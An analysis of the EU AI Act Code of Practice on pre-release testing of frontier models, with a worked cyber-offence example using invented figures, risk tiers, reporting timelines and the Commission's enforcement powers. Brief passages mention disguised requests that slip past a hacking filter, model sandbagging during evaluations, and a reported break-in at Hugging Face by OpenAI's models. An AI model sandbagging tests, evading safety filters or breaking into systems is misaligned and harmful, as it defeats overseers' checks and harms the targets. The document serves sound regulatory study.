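Outside testing also had supporters. Partnership on AI, a non-profit group that includes AI companies, argued in *Shaping the EU AI Act’s Code of Practice* that independent assessment brings in a wider range of expertise and gives people more reason to trust the results. It also asked for stronger legal protection for evaluators in later versions of the code. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for frontier developers, accepts that outsiders can help confirm that a company's internal tests work and its findings are robust. Tlaie and Farrell (2025) argued in *Securing External Deeper-than-black-box GPAI Evaluations* that evaluators need to look inside a model as well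 as at its answers, because its behaviour may not reveal every risk.

The objectors' reading is reasonable, because the Act doesn't require outside testing in every case. But Recital 114 allows a choice only "as appropriate", and a company with a lot of money at stake in a release isn't well placed to be the only judge of its own tests. The shortage of evaluators is a better argument for delay or flexibility than for making outside testing permanently optional. The AI Office found 20 organisations to invite to its July workshop, but some may specialise in policy more than testing, so it's hard to judge from that figure how many qualified evaluators there are.

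### A worked example: cyber offence

METR, a non-profit that evaluates frontier models, wrote its *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025) from the perspective of a hypothetical developer. Companies can use it as a template for their own policies. The testing rules are easier to understand through a single risk. Suppose a company plans to release a model that can write and run software. Customers will use it over the internet and can't download it. The figures that follow are invented.

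Under the Code, the company has to assess the risk of cyber offence even if it sells the model purely as a coding assistant and its customers are mostly honest programmers. The company starts by studying recent ransomware attacks, the skills of the groups behind them and the hacking ability of competing models.

The company then writes a scenario in which five criminals who can program but aren't expert hackers use the model to break into hospital networks and shut down many hospitals at once to demand a ransom. This identifies the attackers, the target, the model's role and the harm. "The model could help hackers" would almost certainly be too vague, since it doesn't specify an attacker for testers to match or a target to simulate. The company should probably add a scenario with expert hackers, because a model that does little for amateurs may still save experts a lot of time.

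To test the model's capability, the company builds a simulated hospital network. It uses a version of the model that does not refuse requests and gives it the hacking tools and computing power that the criminals could obtain. The model takes over the network in 8 of 40 attempts (20%). With so few attempts, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 10% to 35% (a 95% confidence interval).

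A smaller test could easily have missed the problem. If the true success rate is 20%, the chance of seeing no success in five attempts is:

0.8^5 ≈ 0.33

So a company that stopped after five attempts would have about a one-in-three chance of concluding that the model couldn't do the task. Such a small test would be hard to reconcile with the rule on internal validity. Testing only the public version would break the rule on elicitation if that version's refusals kept the score down. The company must also address external validity, for example by recording that its simulated network has no security team and repeating the test on a network that has one.

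Next come the safeguards. The company has a filter that blocks hacking requests, and its red team finds that the filter stops 99% of disguised ones. If each attempt has an independent 1% chance of success, the chance that at least one of 100 attempts gets through is:

1 − 0.99^100 ≈ 0.63

One successful request wouldn't be enough to attack a hospital, and the company might close the criminals' account long before the hundredth attempt. Still, the calculation shows why the blocking rate isn't enough by itself. The company also needs to find out whether an attacker can get through repeatedly, and how much time and skill that takes. It would learn very little about this from a 99% rate against undisguised requests, and measuring that rate would not count as a test under attack.

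The new model beats its predecessor on hacking benchmarks by a clear margin, so the company can't use the "similarly safe or safer" exception. It issues a public call early and appoints an outside team. The team gets 20 business days, a version of the model without refusals and enough computing power to repeat its runs. Three days with the public version would not be enough for a test this complex.

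The company can now model the risk. It estimates that ten criminal groups a year would try to use the model in this way, that 30% of them would get sustained help despite the safeguards, and that 20% of those would succeed against real hospitals. The expected number of successful attacks a year is then:

10 × 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.6

If an average attack did €50 million of damage, the expected damage would be €30 million a year. The range of 10% to 35% for the last step gives between €15 million and about €53 million a year. If the safeguards failed completely and the number of groups stayed the same, the expected damage would be €100 million a year.

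These numbers look more precise than they are. Only the 20% comes from the capability test, and the company assumes that real hospitals are about as hard to attack as its simulated one. The number of groups is largely a judgement, and the 30% is partly a judgement too. The company should also allow for attacks that the same groups would have managed without the model.

The Code would let the company describe the risk instead of calculating it, for example as a moderate probability of very severe harm, if it explained how the evidence supported that description. Calling the risk "low" because the filter blocked 99% of requests would not be enough, since that ignores the model's ability and the persistence of attackers. The company still has to decide whether the estimated risk is acceptable, using criteria from its own Framework.

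## From test results to the decision to release

Under the Code of Practice, the developer decides whether to release its model, but it has to write down beforehand what level of risk it will accept. In the hospital example, the model took over a simulated network in 20% of attempts, and the developer estimated 0.6 successful attacks a year. The developer can't determine from these numbers alone whether it may release the model. It also needs acceptance criteria, which it sets in its own Framework.

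### Risk tiers and the safety margin

Measure 4.1 of the Code's safety chapter, in the copy published by the Future of Life Institute, requires signatories to define *risk tiers* for each systemic risk. A tier is a level of risk, described mainly by what the model can do. Signatories may add other criteria, such as the model's propensities or an estimate of the expected harm, but they must be able to measure whether a model has reached the tier. A tier defined as "takes over our simulated hospital network in at least 10% of attempts" would meet this requirement, but "substantial hacking ability" probably would not.

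At least one tier must be above the level the model has reached, so a company whose model reaches the top tier must add a new one. The Framework must also outline the safeguards for each tier and estimate when the company will have a model that exceeds the highest tier any of its models has reached. For risks outside the compulsory four, a company may use other criteria if tiers aren't suitable.

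Suppose the company in the hospital example has written these tiers for cyber offence (the figures are again invented):

| Tier | Success rate on the simulated network | Safeguards the company requires |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Below 10% | Training the model to refuse hacking requests |
| 2 | 10% to 30% | A filter tested under attack, and monitoring of accounts |
| 3 | Above 30% | Access only for vetted security firms |

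A success rate of 20% puts the model in tier 2. But the company must also leave a *safety margin* for errors in its tests, later improvements to the model and safeguards that attackers get around. The Code requires the margin to be appropriate for the risk but doesn't set its size.

The company can build in a margin by using the top of the confidence interval instead of the measured rate. With 8 successes in 40 attempts, the true rate could plausibly be as high as 35%, so the company would treat the model as tier 3 and offer it only to vetted firms. It could also run more attempts. If the model succeeded in 80 out of 400, the rate would still be 20%, but the interval would shrink to roughly 16% to 24%, which is entirely within tier 2.

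A company that chose its margin this way would have a commercial reason to test more thoroughly. But if the testers had elicited the model's capabilities badly, more attempts would only make a wrong estimate more precise. The margin also has to cover that possibility, and there is no standard formula for it.

The company must then assess the overall risk as well as each risk separately. The Code doesn't explain how to combine, for example, a moderate risk of cyberattacks with a moderate risk of mass manipulation, so this part of the decision will usually rest on judgement.

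### The duty not to proceed

Under Measure 4.2, a signatory may develop, release or use a model only if it has found the risks acceptable. If it finds them unacceptable, or can foresee that they soon will be, it must add safeguards and repeat the assessment before proceeding. It may also have to hold the model back, restrict who can use it or withdraw a version already on the market.

If the company in the example wanted a general release, it might build a better filter. It would then have to test the new filter by attacking it, revise its estimate that 30% of criminal groups would get sustained help, and decide again whether the risk was acceptable.

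The weak point is that the company wrote the standard and judges its own model against it. Another developer could set the threshold for tier 3 at 50% and give everyone access to a model with the same test results. It would have to justify that threshold in its Framework, and the AI Office could object, but the Code contains no step at which the AI Office approves the tiers. A company must also state in its Framework whether outsiders, including governments, have any influence on the release decision other than through the external evaluations, but it could apparently answer that they have none.

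The Code tries to separate the people who build a model from those who check its risks. The European Commission's October 2026 study of this commitment lists four responsibilities that a company must assign: overseeing the risk process, managing the risks, supporting and monitoring that work, and providing assurance that it is adequate. In one arrangement that satisfies the Code, a board committee oversees the process and executives such as the head of research manage the risks. Another executive, perhaps a chief risk officer, monitors that work and can't also run research or product development. The Code doesn't give that executive a veto over the release.

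Several recent proposals respond to the freedom this leaves developers. *Managing Biological Risks from General-Purpose AI Models under the EU AI Act*, an October 2026 report from the AI governance research organisation GovAI, found that providers have "considerable discretion" in evaluating biological risks and reporting them to the AI Office. Providers use different methods, baselines and reporting formats, which makes their results hard to compare. The report recommended linking each capability threshold to a specific response. The Code already requires an outline of the safeguards for each tier, but an outline can be vague enough to allow almost any response.

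GovAI also found that developers less consistently address trusted access programmes, in which selected users get abilities that a company withholds from the public. In the hospital example, limiting the model to vetted security firms would reduce the number of possible attackers, but the company would also need to assess this arrangement because those firms would get a very capable hacking tool.

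Martino Lena proposed a public taxonomy of the choices behind safety claims, which would make those choices visible without forcing every company to make the same ones. An open letter to EU leaders went further and called for the EU to build its own capacity to check claims about computing power and test results, according to Uuk (2026) in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*. The signatories, who included two members of the European Parliament and the computer scientist Stuart Russell, objected that the most demanding duties depend on providers' own declarations.

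There is a reasonable case for letting companies write their own tiers, because nobody has agreed on an acceptable chance of an AI-assisted attack on hospitals, and a hacking score that looked alarming in July 2025 may be ordinary now. But a regulator that accepts each company's own standard needs to see exactly how the company applied it. A taxonomy would help with comparisons, while the verification in the open letter would address the more serious problem of companies reporting wrong results.

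### What goes into the Model Report

The Model Report is the AI Office's main source on how a signatory reached its decision. It covers one model, or several if the company can't sensibly explain them separately. It begins with how the company built the model, how it expects people to use it and which versions it will offer. The company must supply the *system prompt*, the standing instructions that the model receives before a user types anything.

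The most important part is probably the justification for proceeding. The company must explain in detail why it considers the risks acceptable, how large its safety margins are and how it made the decision, including whether the external evaluators influenced it. It must also list the foreseeable conditions under which its reasoning would no longer hold, and update the report if any of them occurs. In the hospital example, one such condition might be that attackers find a method that repeatedly gets past the filter.

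The report must contain all evaluation results relevant to understanding the systemic risks, whether or not they support the release. For each evaluation, the company describes the tasks, the scoring and the elicitation, and compares the scores with human performance where that makes sense. It must also compare the risk from the fully elicited model with the risk when safeguards are in place. In the hospital scenario, the company would have to report the expected damage both without working safeguards (€100 million a year) and with them (€30 million).

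At least five random samples of inputs and outputs must accompany each relevant evaluation. They let officials read what the model actually did instead of relying on a score, and because the samples are random, the company can't pick only the reassuring ones. Five is a small number, however. In the hospital test, 8 of the 40 attempts succeeded, and the chance that five random samples contain none of those eight is:

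(32 × 31 × 30 × 29 × 28) ÷ (40 × 39 × 38 × 37 × 36) ≈ 0.31

The minimum sample would therefore contain no successful attack nearly a third of the time. The Code partly makes up for this by requiring the company to add any record that materially helps explain a risk, which should include a successful attack, and to supply more random samples if the AI Office asks. But officials would need to know there was something to ask about, and behaviour that appears in only 1% of attempts would be absent from five samples about 95% of the time.

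The Model Report also includes external evaluators' reports, if they are available and confidentiality allows it. The evaluators keep control over publishing their findings, and including a report doesn't mean the company endorses it. The company must explain why it chose those evaluators and describe the access and resources they received, unless it arranges for the evaluators to describe these to the AI Office directly. Hearing from the evaluators seems preferable, since they know best whether their access and resources were sufficient.

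Other parts of the report cover the safeguards and their limitations, protection against theft of the model, and the company's plans for developing it over the next six months. The company must also report anything about the model that changes the risks from AI more widely, such as a training technique that makes powerful models much cheaper to build. Small and medium-sized companies may give less detail where they lack the capacity.

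The AI Office gets the report without redactions, except where national security law requires them. Companies send it through EU SEND, a secure document platform, according to the European Commission's *Guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models*. A signatory has to publish only summaries of its Framework and Model Reports, and only as far as this is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risks. It may remove commercially sensitive details. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, for example, is both the public summary of the company's Framework under the Code and the document that California's frontier AI law requires.

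### A timeline for one release

Suppose a signatory plans to release a new flagship model on Monday 1 March 2027. It has already notified the Commission but hasn't yet found an external evaluator. Leaving aside public holidays, its schedule could look like this:

| Date in 2027 | What happens |
|---|---|
| Monday 4 January | The company opens a public call for external evaluators |
| Friday 29 January | The call closes after 20 business days |
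| Monday 1 February | The test window opens |
| Monday 15 February | Last day to confirm the Framework |
| Monday 22 February | Last day to send the AI Office a Framework confirmed on 15 February |
| Friday 26 February | The test window closes after 20 business days |
| Monday 1 March | The company releases the model; the Model Report is due |
| Monday 22 March | The full Model Report is due if the AI Office accepts the maximum delay |
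| Wednesday 1 September | An updated Model Report is due, unless an exception applies |

The Framework may be due earlier than the table shows, because the deadline is four weeks after notification. If the company had given notice on 4 January, the deadline would be 1 February. Most large developers already have a Framework and would only need to keep it up to date.

A company writing its first Framework could confirm it on 15 February, when the tests are half finished. By then it might know that its model succeeds in 20% of attempts, and could set the next tier at 30% with that result in mind. A Framework confirmed before testing would be more convincing. An established developer could also change its tiers during testing, since the Code doesn't clearly apply the two-week deadline to updates. It would have to record what it changed and why, and send the AI Office the new version within five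 business days of confirming it.

The end of the schedule is even tighter. The 20 business days include time to analyse the test results, but this company would have only one weekend to model the risk, decide whether it is acceptable and finish the report. If the tests showed that the model needed a better filter, the company could not build and test one by Monday and would have to postpone the release. The company would be wiser to begin testing by early January, which would mean looking for evaluators in the autumn.

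To make releases easier, the Code lets a company provide its Model Report up to 15 business days late if the AI Office considers the company to be acting in good faith and the company sends an interim report without delay. The interim report must justify the decision to proceed and describe any changes in the wider risk landscape, but it doesn't have to include the evaluation results, the random samples or the external evaluators' reports.

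So for three weeks, the public might be using the model while the AI Office has the company's argument that it is safe but not most of the supporting evidence. Even with no delay, the full report could arrive on the morning of the release. The Code doesn't require a company to wait for officials to read the report before releasing the model, although the company can send it sooner. The Commission can order a withdrawal later, but that would do little about copies of an open-weight model that people had already downloaded.

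Before 1 March, the AI Office would know from the notification and the Framework that the model is coming and how the company intends to judge it, but not what the tests found.

### Updates after release

The company must update its Model Report when it has reasonable grounds to believe that its justification for the release no longer holds. Triggers include a condition on the company's own list being met, a serious incident or near miss, a new way of using the model, and better evaluation methods that cast doubt on the original results.

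An incident or near miss involving another company's similar model is enough, so the break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's models could have given other developers reason to review their reports. Under the Code, companies should make such updates within a "reasonable" time, with no set number of days. Once a company confirms an update, it has five business days to give the AI Office access. Serious incidents have separate and much shorter reporting deadlines, such as five days for a major cybersecurity breach.

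The timing is stricter when the company changes the model on purpose. If further training, new tools or more computing power for each answer would materially change what the model can do in a way that undermines the original justification, the company must finish a new full assessment and update the report before it releases the change. Suppose the company decides in June 2027 to let its model work on a task for ten hours instead of one. That could raise the success rate on the simulated network considerably without any new training, so the company would probably have to repeat the test first. A change to the model's tone wouldn't normally require this.

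The company must also provide an updated report at least every six months if the model is among the most capable it has on the market. It can skip this update in any of these cases:

- The model's capabilities, its propensities and the tools and other resources available to it haven't changed since the last report.
- The company will release a more capable model in less than a month.
- The model counts as "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model for every risk the company has identified.

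The first exception is sensible if the model really is unchanged, but outside developments, such as new hacking software, could still make it more dangerous. The company would then have to rely on the general rule about reasonable grounds, which works only if somebody notices the added danger. Signatories must monitor their models after release partly for this reason.

A signatory must review its Framework every 12 months, or sooner if it has reason to doubt it. It must check whether the Framework's criteria are still adequate and whether it has followed them. If it has not followed them, it must record the reasons.

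### What signing changes

These deadlines all come from the Code, which a company can decline to sign. The main benefit the European Commission promises signatories in its *General FAQ* is that officials will focus on whether they follow the Code, and will trust them more because their methods are already visible. Bertuzzi (2025) reported in *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released* that signatories also expected smaller fines. The US administration accused the Commission of forcing American companies to sign.

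Signing the Code doesn't protect a company from a finding that it broke the law. The Code's objectives, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Code of Practice Explorer*, state that adherence "does not constitute conclusive evidence of compliance". A company could send every report on time and still breach Article 55 if its tests were too weak to assess the risk properly. The AI Office would probably have to explain what the company missed, since the Commission has accepted the Code as an adequate way to demonstrate compliance.

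The European Commission also promised signatories that, until August 2026, it would not fault them for breaking the Act if they needed time to put all their commitments into practice. That promise has expired, and signatories can now be fined like everyone else.

A company that doesn't sign the Code must report its measures to the AI Office and explain how they meet its legal duties, for example with a *gap analysis* that compares them with the Code. If it hasn't arranged external evaluations, it could describe what it does instead and argue that this assesses the risk equally well. The European Commission warns that companies that don't sign may get more requests for information and for access to their models, and may have to give more detail about later changes.

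In practice, providers that have not signed the Code will find it hard to avoid, because it seems to have become the standard for them too. GovAI notes that the Code informs the Commission's view of alternative approaches. Mätzler, a lawyer who represents AI providers before the AI Office, found that the Office's first formal requests for information were written on the assumption that a provider has either signed the Code or complies with its three chapters by other means.

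The timing still differs because the Code requires signatories to hand over a Model Report by the day of release, while the Act has no equivalent deadline. A non-signatory must notify the Commission about its model and keep technical documentation ready, but the AI Office may have to ask before it sees the test results.

Signatories can withdraw at any time, and they have to sign again if the Code changes. The European Commission has promised to review the Code at least every two years, so the first review should come by July 2027. Some companies could refuse to sign a stricter version, which gives companies some influence over the text.

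### Who has signed

The Code's other two chapters cover transparency and copyright and apply to providers of general-purpose models more widely. In September 2026, the European Commission listed 21 companies that had signed the whole Code.

| Position | Companies |
|---|---|
| Signed all three chapters | Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI, along with AI Studio Delta, Aleph Alpha, Almawave, Black Forest Labs, Bria AI, Cohere, Domyn, Dweve, Fastweb, IBM, LINAGORA, Open Hippo, Pleias, ServiceNow and WRITER |
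| Signed only Safety and Security | xAI |
| Publicly refused | Meta |

xAI must show by other means that it meets the Act's rules on transparency and copyright. For pre-release testing, it has made the same commitments as OpenAI or Google. Meta argued that the Code restricts innovation, as Euronews reported when the first 26 signatories were announced in August 2025. The leading Chinese developers, such as Alibaba and Moonshot, don't appear on the list either. Their absence doesn't show that they refused, because companies can sign at any time and the Commission doesn't publish a list of those that said no.

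The list has become shorter since April 2026, when the European Commission's version had 28 names besides xAI. By September, eight of them were no longer on it, including Accexible, Lawise and Virtuo Turing, and AI Studio Delta had joined. None of the eight is a leading developer of frontier models, so their departure probably makes little difference to pre-release testing.

The number of signatures is a poor measure of how much testing the Code produces, because many signatories are small or specialised developers. It matters more that Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI, OpenAI and xAI have all accepted the safety chapter, while Meta has not. Christoph (2026), in *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*, argued that Meta would have a real incentive to sign if the AI Office visibly scrutinised non-signatories more closely. If it treated both groups alike, companies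 would have less reason to accept the Code's deadlines and external evaluators.

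## The Commission's powers to inspect, block and fine

The European Commission has the same legal powers over every provider of general-purpose models, whether or not it has signed the Code. Article 88 of the AI Act makes the Commission the only authority that can enforce the rules on these models, and the AI Office carries out the enforcement. National authorities can ask the AI Office to investigate a possible breach, according to the recitals reproduced by Springlex (2024), but they can't fine a model provider. Christoph expected central enforcement to avoid the unevenness seen under the EU's data protection law, which 27 national authorities apply.

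The AI Office regards informal "technical compliance dialogues" with providers as "a first tool of choice", according to the European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*. The Office may use its formal powers if these talks are not enough.

| Formal power | What must come first |
|---|---|
| Request information (Article 91) | No earlier step |
| Evaluate the model (Article 92) | Consultation of the board of member states, and either insufficient information or a systemic risk to investigate |
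| Request measures (Article 93) | For risk mitigation, an evaluation that raised serious concern; for withdrawal, no earlier step |
| Impose a fine (Article 101) | Preliminary findings and a chance for the provider to answer them |

The AI Office may hold a *structured dialogue* with the provider before using any of the first three powers, but it doesn't have to. The Commission doesn't have to use the powers in order either, so it could fine a company for skipping its tests without having evaluated the model.

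### How a case can begin

The AI Office can start looking into a provider on its own initiative, for instance because a Model Report seems to lack detail. The scientific panel can also send it a *qualified alert*. The European Commission's *Article 90* allows an alert if the panel suspects that a model poses a concrete risk at EU level, or that it meets the conditions for systemic risk. An alert for the second reason could reveal a provider that never notified the Commission. A simple majority of the panel's members must support an alert, according to Springlex's *Article 18 Procedure to issue qualified alerts* (2025). The Commission can decide not to act on an alert.

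Companies that build products on someone else's model can complain under Article 89 if they think the provider has broken its duties, including the duty to test. The European Commission's *Complaints channel for downstream providers using general-purpose AI models* (2026) provides a form for this. Complainants must give reasons and identify themselves.

Fear of retaliation could discourage complaints. Uuk (2026) warned in *Feedback on the Draft Implementing Regulation on Evaluations and Enforcement Proceedings* that a provider might retaliate by raising prices or cutting off access to its model, and asked the Commission to keep complainants' identities confidential by default. The Commission promises to handle complaints confidentially, but its final procedural rules do not specifically protect a complainant's identity. PPC Land's *EU AI Office opens three complaint routes covering Google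 and Meta systems* noted that the company under investigation can access the file as part of its defence.

Employees and others who work with a provider can report the provider anonymously through a separate whistleblower tool. They may be the most useful source on testing, because customers rarely see how a developer tested its model. The general complaints tool doesn't accept complaints about providers' duties under Articles 53 to 55. A member of the public who suspects that a company skipped its tests therefore has no formal way to complain, though the AI Office is free to act on a tip.

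### Requests for information

Under Article 91 of the AI Act, the Commission may request the documentation a provider must keep under the Act, and any other information it needs to judge compliance. It must state the purpose of the request, the deadline and the possible fines. In the hospital example, the company gave the AI Office five random samples from its 40 hacking attempts. The AI Office could use Article 91 to request the records of all 40.

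Mätzler reported that the AI Office's first formal requests carried the heading "Simple request for information". This could mislead a provider, because the EU's new rules for AI systems allow a company to decline to answer a "simple request". Under Article 91, a provider may not decline, and the Commission can fine one that fails to comply.

### Evaluations by the Commission

If the records don't settle the matter, the AI Office can test the model or appoint independent experts to do so. In the hospital example, the experts could repeat the hacking test 400 times or attack the filter the company relied on. The AI Office doesn't have to request information first if it is investigating systemic risk.

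The procedure is in the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), which took effect on 10 August 2026. When the Commission requests access to a model, its decision must specify the technical means, the conditions and the time limit. The access may include:

- the source code and the model's weights (its parameters)
- the computers that host the model
- the ability to inspect and change the system's state while the model is running
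- every level of access that the provider gives its own staff.

The provider must also make sure that technical restrictions don't materially impede the evaluation. Access through the ordinary customer interface would often be too limited. Uuk cited METR's preliminary 2025 evaluation of OpenAI's o3 model, in which METR warned that its setup was "not robust to sandbagging [deliberate underperformance] by the model".

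It is less clear whether the Commission can demand access before a model's release. Article 92 doesn't address timing, so the answer depends on the same disputed question of how far the Act covers models still in development. The Commission would have a stronger case if the model shared its pre-training run with one already on the market.

### Security and the choice of experts

In its response to the draft regulation, *Consultation on detailed arrangements on GPAI model evaluations and proceedings* (2026), the technology lobby group CCIA Europe called the access allowed by the draft unlimited and disproportionate. It wanted the Commission to prefer access through an application programming interface (API), the connection that customers' software uses, and to request access to the model itself only as a last resort. The adopted text requires access to be "appropriate to the objectives of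 the evaluation" but doesn't rank the methods. A provider could still use that condition to resist a request for the weights if the evaluators only needed to measure how often a filter fails.

Logging caused a sharper dispute. The regulation lets the Commission require a provider to disable logs that could record the Commission's access to the model. Uuk welcomed this because a company that can watch the tests could adapt the model's behaviour to them. CCIA Europe replied that companies need logs to detect intruders, and that Article 55 obliges them to protect models with systemic risk against cyberattacks. CCIA Europe suggested controlled testing environments that would keep the tests confidential without disabling the logs.

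The Commission's March 2026 draft would have let it order providers to "disable and remove" logging measures, according to PPC Land's *EU draft reveals how Brussels will probe and fine AI model providers* (2026). The Commission made only a small concession in the final version, which keeps "disable" but drops "remove". It may use the power only as far as necessary to protect the integrity and confidentiality of the evaluation. A sensible compromise, which the regulation permits but doesn't require, would be to turn off the logs of evaluators' questions while still recording any attempt to copy the weights.

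When the Commission appoints outside experts, it must consider their ties to AI companies, including contracts over at least the previous 12 months. A contract doesn't automatically disqualify an expert. Each expert must file a declaration of interests, as Uuk had requested. Uuk also proposed barring experts from working for model providers for 12 months after their appointment, because the hope of a job could influence their findings, but the adopted text doesn't include this restriction.

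CCIA Europe's complaint that providers couldn't object to an expert partly succeeded. A provider may now submit reasoned observations, and the Commission may dismiss the expert if these "manifestly and unequivocally" prove that the expert doesn't meet the criteria. The Commission must also assess experts' information security before appointing them and may dismiss those who fail to protect secrets. It can still appoint members of the scientific panel directly, although CCIA Europe saw a conflict of interest in letting the same people raise alerts and carry out evaluations.

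### Required measures and binding commitments

The European Commission's *Article 93* covers what the Commission can ask a provider to change. It may request:

- steps to comply with Articles 53 and 54, which deal with matters such as documentation, copyright and representation in the EU
- measures to reduce a systemic risk, if an evaluation under Article 92 has raised "serious and substantiated concern"
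- restrictions on the model's availability, or its withdrawal or recall.

Although the article speaks of requests, a provider that ignores one can be fined.

The list doesn't mention Article 55, which contains the testing duty, so the Commission has no express power under Article 93 to order a company to carry out missing tests. The omission may be a drafting mistake. The Commission could still fine the company for the breach, or ask it to restrict the model until the tests are done. On the wording alone, the Commission needs a prior evaluation to make a provider add safeguards, but not to have a model withdrawn. In practice, the Commission is likely to prefer milder steps because it must act proportionately, and a company facing withdrawal would have good reason to do the tests voluntarily.

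The company could formalise its offer through a structured dialogue. If the provider of a model with systemic risk offers to reduce that risk, the Commission can make the commitments binding and declare that it has no further grounds for action. Christoph compared this to EU competition cases in which companies promise to change their conduct and avoid a formal finding of infringement. In the hospital example, the company might commit to limiting the model to vetted security firms until outside evaluators have tested a better filter.

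The Commission can reopen proceedings closed by such a settlement if the provider breaks its commitments, if the closure was based on false or incomplete information, or if the systemic risk changes significantly. CCIA Europe had objected that the draft allowed reopening "at any time". The adopted text drops those words, but its list of grounds is not exhaustive.

### Emergency orders under Article 5(3)

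Article 5(3) of the implementing regulation gives the Commission its fastest way to block a model. Before opening proceedings, the Commission may order interim measures, "including preventing a general-purpose AI model from being made available on the market". It can do this only if there is an urgent risk of serious damage to health, safety or another public interest covered by the Act, and if it makes a *prima facie* finding of infringement, meaning that the evidence at first sight points to a breach.

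This differs from licensing because the release goes ahead unless the Commission intervenes, and the Commission has to find the problem and justify the order.

The Commission may have very little time to act before a model is released, since even a signatory's Model Report isn't due until the day of release. There might not be an infringement before then, since the company may still have time to finish the tests. The Commission would have a clearer case before release if the company had failed to notify it of the model. Otherwise, the power will probably be more useful on release day or soon afterwards.

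Suppose the Model Report in the hospital example arrived on 1 March and showed that the company had never tested its filter under attack. The Commission could treat this as a prima facie failure to assess and mitigate systemic risk, and order the company to suspend the model. The company could comply within hours because customers use the model over the internet.

CCIA Europe warned that interim measures could disrupt many products built on the model and be technically unworkable for open-source models. Uuk saw products' reliance on one model as a reason to act quickly, because a fault in it can soon affect many products and users. Uuk also called it arbitrary to allow interim measures only before proceedings open, because long investigations can uncover new dangers. The Commission kept that limit, so it would apparently have to rely on Article 93 once proceedings have begun.

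### The dispute over the legal basis

CCIA Europe asked the Commission to remove Article 5(3). It argued that EU law allows such interim measures only for AI systems, not for the models they are built on, and that an implementing regulation can't add powers missing from the law it implements.

The text gives that argument some support. The regulation cites Articles 92(6) and 101(6) of the Act as its legal basis. The first authorises detailed rules for evaluations, and the second detailed rules and procedural safeguards for cases that may end in a fine. Neither mentions interim measures. The Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, contains its own power to order interim measures and requires them to have a fixed duration, whereas Article 5(3) sets no time limit.

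The Commission's best defence is probably that Article 93 already lets it ask a provider to restrict or withdraw a model. On that view, Article 5(3) just sets stricter conditions for using an existing power in an emergency. This answers CCIA Europe's claim that the Act gives the Commission no comparable power over models. The defence is weaker on the form of the order, because Article 93 provides for requests and doesn't mention provisional findings of infringement.

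The legal basis of an order also affects what happens if a provider disobeys it. *Article 101* lets the Commission fine a provider for ignoring a measure requested under Article 93, but it doesn't mention orders under Article 5(3). A fine would be easier to defend if the Commission based an emergency order on both provisions.

CCIA Europe also objected that Article 5(3) gives providers no right to be heard. Article 94 of the AI Act partly addresses this by giving model providers the procedural rights in Article 18 of the EU's market surveillance regulation, as the recitals also explain (Springlex, 2024). Under Article 18, an authority normally hears a company before acting against it. In an emergency it may act first, but it must then hear the company as soon as possible and review the measure promptly.

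No company appears to have challenged Article 5(3) in court. The deadline for challenging an EU regulation directly is usually a little over two months after publication, so it has probably passed. A provider that received an order could still ask the EU courts to annul it and argue in that case that Article 5(3) is invalid.

### Calculating the maximum fine

Under Article 101, the Commission can fine a provider that intentionally or negligently breaks the Act's rules on models. It can also impose a fine for refusing access to a model, ignoring a requested measure, or failing to answer a request for information correctly and completely. The same ceiling applies in every case:

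maximum fine = the higher of 3% of worldwide annual turnover and €15 million

The calculation uses turnover from the preceding financial year. The two amounts are equal at a turnover of €500 million.

| Worldwide turnover | 3% of turnover | Maximum fine |
|---|---|---|
| €100 million | €3 million | €15 million |
| €500 million | €15 million | €15 million |
| €1 billion | €30 million | €30 million |
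| €20 billion | €600 million | €600 million |

Christoph gives a lower maximum fine of 1% of turnover or €7.5 million for refusing information or access. Article 101 contains no such reduction, so a company with a turnover of €20 billion could be fined up to €600 million for withholding its test records. The lower figures match a separate maximum in Article 99 for giving misleading information about AI systems.

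The maximum fine for a company with an annual turnover above €500 million equals about 11 days of revenue. That might not deter a company that expects to gain much more by releasing a model early. Having to withdraw a model for several months could cost a large developer far more than the fine. The maximum is proportionally higher for small companies, since €15 million is 15% of a turnover of €100 million.

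When setting a fine, the Commission must consider the nature, gravity and duration of the infringement and keep the fine proportionate. It must also consider the provider's commitments under the Code, which could reduce a signatory's fine. The Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase a fine.

A *periodic penalty payment*, which keeps growing until a company complies, would put more pressure on a provider that resisted. Article 101 mentions these payments, but Uuk pointed out that neither the Act nor the draft regulation set out the grounds for imposing them or a maximum amount. The adopted regulation doesn't either, so the Commission would find it hard to justify a daily charge against a model provider.

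### The provider's defence

Before imposing a fine, the Commission must send the provider its preliminary findings and allow at least 21 days for a written reply. The draft had set the minimum at 14 days, and CCIA Europe had asked for four weeks, or up to two months in complex cases.

Three weeks is enough to dispute the Commission's reasoning but may be too short to produce new evidence. Under the Code, 20 business days, about four weeks, is an adequate minimum for most model tests. If the Commission found that the hospital company had tested its filter badly, the company might need an extension to run a better test. It would have to apply before the deadline and give reasons, and the Commission could refuse.

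The reply is limited to 50 pages. CCIA Europe asked for exceptions in complex technical cases, but the adopted regulation doesn't provide them. Each page can hold 4,700 characters, and proportionate annexes of evidence don't count towards the limit, so a provider could submit a long argument together with its test records.

Access to the Commission's file is more restricted. The provider receives the documents mentioned in the preliminary findings, with confidential passages removed. Normally, only named outside lawyers, economists and technical experts may read the full file, and they can't share it with the provider. This protects competitors' secrets, but it could make a technical defence harder if the engineers who built the model can't see a document their advisers need explained. The advisers have only a week to ask for a version they may show the provider.

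The Commission normally has five years from an infringement to impose a fine. If the infringement is ongoing, the five years start when it ends. Any step in the investigation, such as a request for information, restarts the five years. The total can't exceed ten years, not counting any time a case is before the Court of Justice.

Suppose a company releases an untested model in March 2027 and completes the missing tests on 1 September 2027. If the infringement ends that day, the Commission has five years, until September 2032, to impose a fine. A request for information in September 2030 would restart the five-year period and move the deadline to September 2035. Further steps could extend it again, but no later than September 2037. CCIA Europe wanted investigative steps to pause the period instead of restarting it. The Commission kept the restart, which makes it harder for a provider to avoid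 a fine by drawing out an investigation.

### What the Digital Omnibus changed

The Digital Omnibus, formally the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), didn't change Articles 88 to 94 or Article 101. It expanded the AI Office's role in supervising AI *systems*, which are products, such as chatbots, built on models.

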